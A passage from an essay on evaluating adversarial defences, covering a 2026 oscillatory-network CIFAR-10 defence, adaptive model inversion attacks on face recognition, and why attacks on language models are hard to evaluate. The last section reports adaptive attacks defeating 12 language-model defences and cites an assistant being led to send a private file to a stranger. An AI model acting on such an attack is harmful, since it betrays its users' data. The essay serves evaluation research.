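Cost is unlikely to prevent such testing. In the earlier version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, and an agent needed one to two and a half days to attempt all 75. A conference could therefore run an agent on every submitted defence. A successful attack would be easy to verify, but a failed one would be only weak evidence that the defence is robust, because even the best combination of agents in 2025 failed to break most of the real defences.

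### A defence claimed in September 2026

Some designers now do much more to test their own work. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network trained without adversarial examples. For comparison, they list two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, with 73.71% and 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. They say the accuracies aren't directly comparable, because their own network is randomised and needed a different version of AutoAttack. The network with 75.28% uses MeanSparse, and a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. They estimate that their network needed 358 times less computation to train than the one with 73.71%.

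Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, replaces ordinary neurons with small arrows of length 1 that turn under one another's influence. In simplified notation, each arrow xᵢ repeatedly changes to

$$x_i\leftarrow\text{norm}\Big(x_i+\gamma\Big[\Omega_i x_i+\text{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(y_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

The first term in the square brackets rotates the arrow at a learned rate. The second combines a signal yᵢ from the image with the pull of neighbouring arrows, using strengths Jᵢⱼ that the network also learns. "Proj" keeps only the part of this combined pull that can turn the arrow, γ sets the size of the step, and "norm" restores the arrow's length to 1. The designers hope that if a perturbation turns a few arrows, their neighbours will pull them back. Before it learns the labels, the network also trains to predict one altered view of an image from another.

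The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 20 gradients averaged at each step. They tested five separately trained networks, whose robust accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. They also ran several further attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same limit:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack (uses only output scores) | 81.81% |
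| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63% |
| PGD examples transferred from another network | 70.59% |

Several of these results are what we would expect if the gradients were informative. PGD succeeds more often with more steps, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does worse than the attacks that do. When the designers used arrows in four dimensions instead of two, the same AutoAttack test reduced accuracy to 0.03%, so it does work on networks of this general kind. A similar network kept 76.81% accuracy with the random starting directions switched off, which suggests that something other than the randomness stops the attack.

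The transfer result suggests the opposite. The adversarial examples came from an ordinary ResNet-50, yet they fooled the new network more often than attacks that used its own gradients. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among the five warning signs from 2018. Whatever the reason for the transfer result, the tested network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues point this out and write that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

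The transfer result also reduces the gain they can claim for the training method. Under AutoAttack, the prediction stage seems to add 11.65 percentage points, because the same oscillating network has 64.98% accuracy without it. Under the transfer attack, accuracy is 70.59% with the prediction stage and 67.05% without it. Comparing each network's lowest measured accuracy gives a gain of 5.6 points.

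Habibi and colleagues don't report an attack designed for the oscillating neurons, or a test in which ε grows until accuracy reaches chance. They also don't vary the number of gradients that AutoAttack averages. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences leaves out the targeted attack that was usually the strongest part of the standard version. They could run the standard version on the network without random starting directions, but don't report doing so. They could also transfer adversarial examples from a second oscillating network, which should resemble the target more closely than a ResNet-50 does. Thermometer encoding had shown a similar gap before BPDA lowered its accuracy much further. That is a reason to run these tests, though a very different network may give a different result.

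### Beyond image classification

Fixed attacks have also misled privacy researchers. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct faces from its training data. The attacker adjusts the input of an image generator until the network recognises the output as a chosen person. An independent classifier then checks whether the reconstructed face shows that person.

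In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer found that researchers often tested defences with one attack at its published settings, even when the defence altered the gradients that the attack relies on. Replacing the attack's loss function and making its initial learning rate ten times larger multiplied its success rate by 1.16 to 6.59 on FaceScrub, a standard collection of faces. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was against a defence called NegLS.

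They compare this directly with the history of adversarial examples. The parallel is close, but the new attack also did better on the undefended network, where its success rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS therefore still seems to provide some protection, but much less than it appeared to in the original test.

The measured leakage depends on the judge as well as the attack. For one adversarially trained network, the usual judge recognised the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained judge did so in 90.1% of the same images. Adversarial examples don't need such a judge, because the correct label is known and a program can check whether the classifier returns it.

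*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially defeated 12 well-known defences of language models. Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are harder to evaluate than image classifiers, partly because text has no clear measure of distortion. An image classifier's designer can promise correct labels for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, but an attacker can rewrite the whole request to a language model, and there is no agreed distance at which a rewording becomes a different question.

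One objection is that the distances used for images were never very meaningful either. Researchers chose L2 and L∞ because they are easy to calculate with, and real attackers don't have to respect them. A precise distortion limit also didn't prevent the mistakes in Sabre's evaluation, where the reported accuracy was wrong by about 90 percentage points.

Another objection is that some attacks on language models don't need a distortion measure. If the attacker wants an assistant to send a private file to a stranger, the evaluator can allow any text and check whether the assistant sent the file, which is as easy as checking for a wrong label. This works less well when the harm lies in the content of an answer, because someone has to judge how harmful the answer is, and two judges may disagree, as they did over the reconstructed faces.

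Rando and colleagues' point is stronger for recognising a failed attack. Three of the five warning signs from 2018 depend on a distortion limit, such as when raising the limit barely increases the attack's success rate. Certificates need a limit too, since a proof has to state which inputs it covers. An evaluator of a language model can instead increase the number of queries or the amount of computation and see whether the attack succeeds more often. But if it doesn't, the evaluator has no equivalent of the all-grey image to prove that a working attack would have succeeded.
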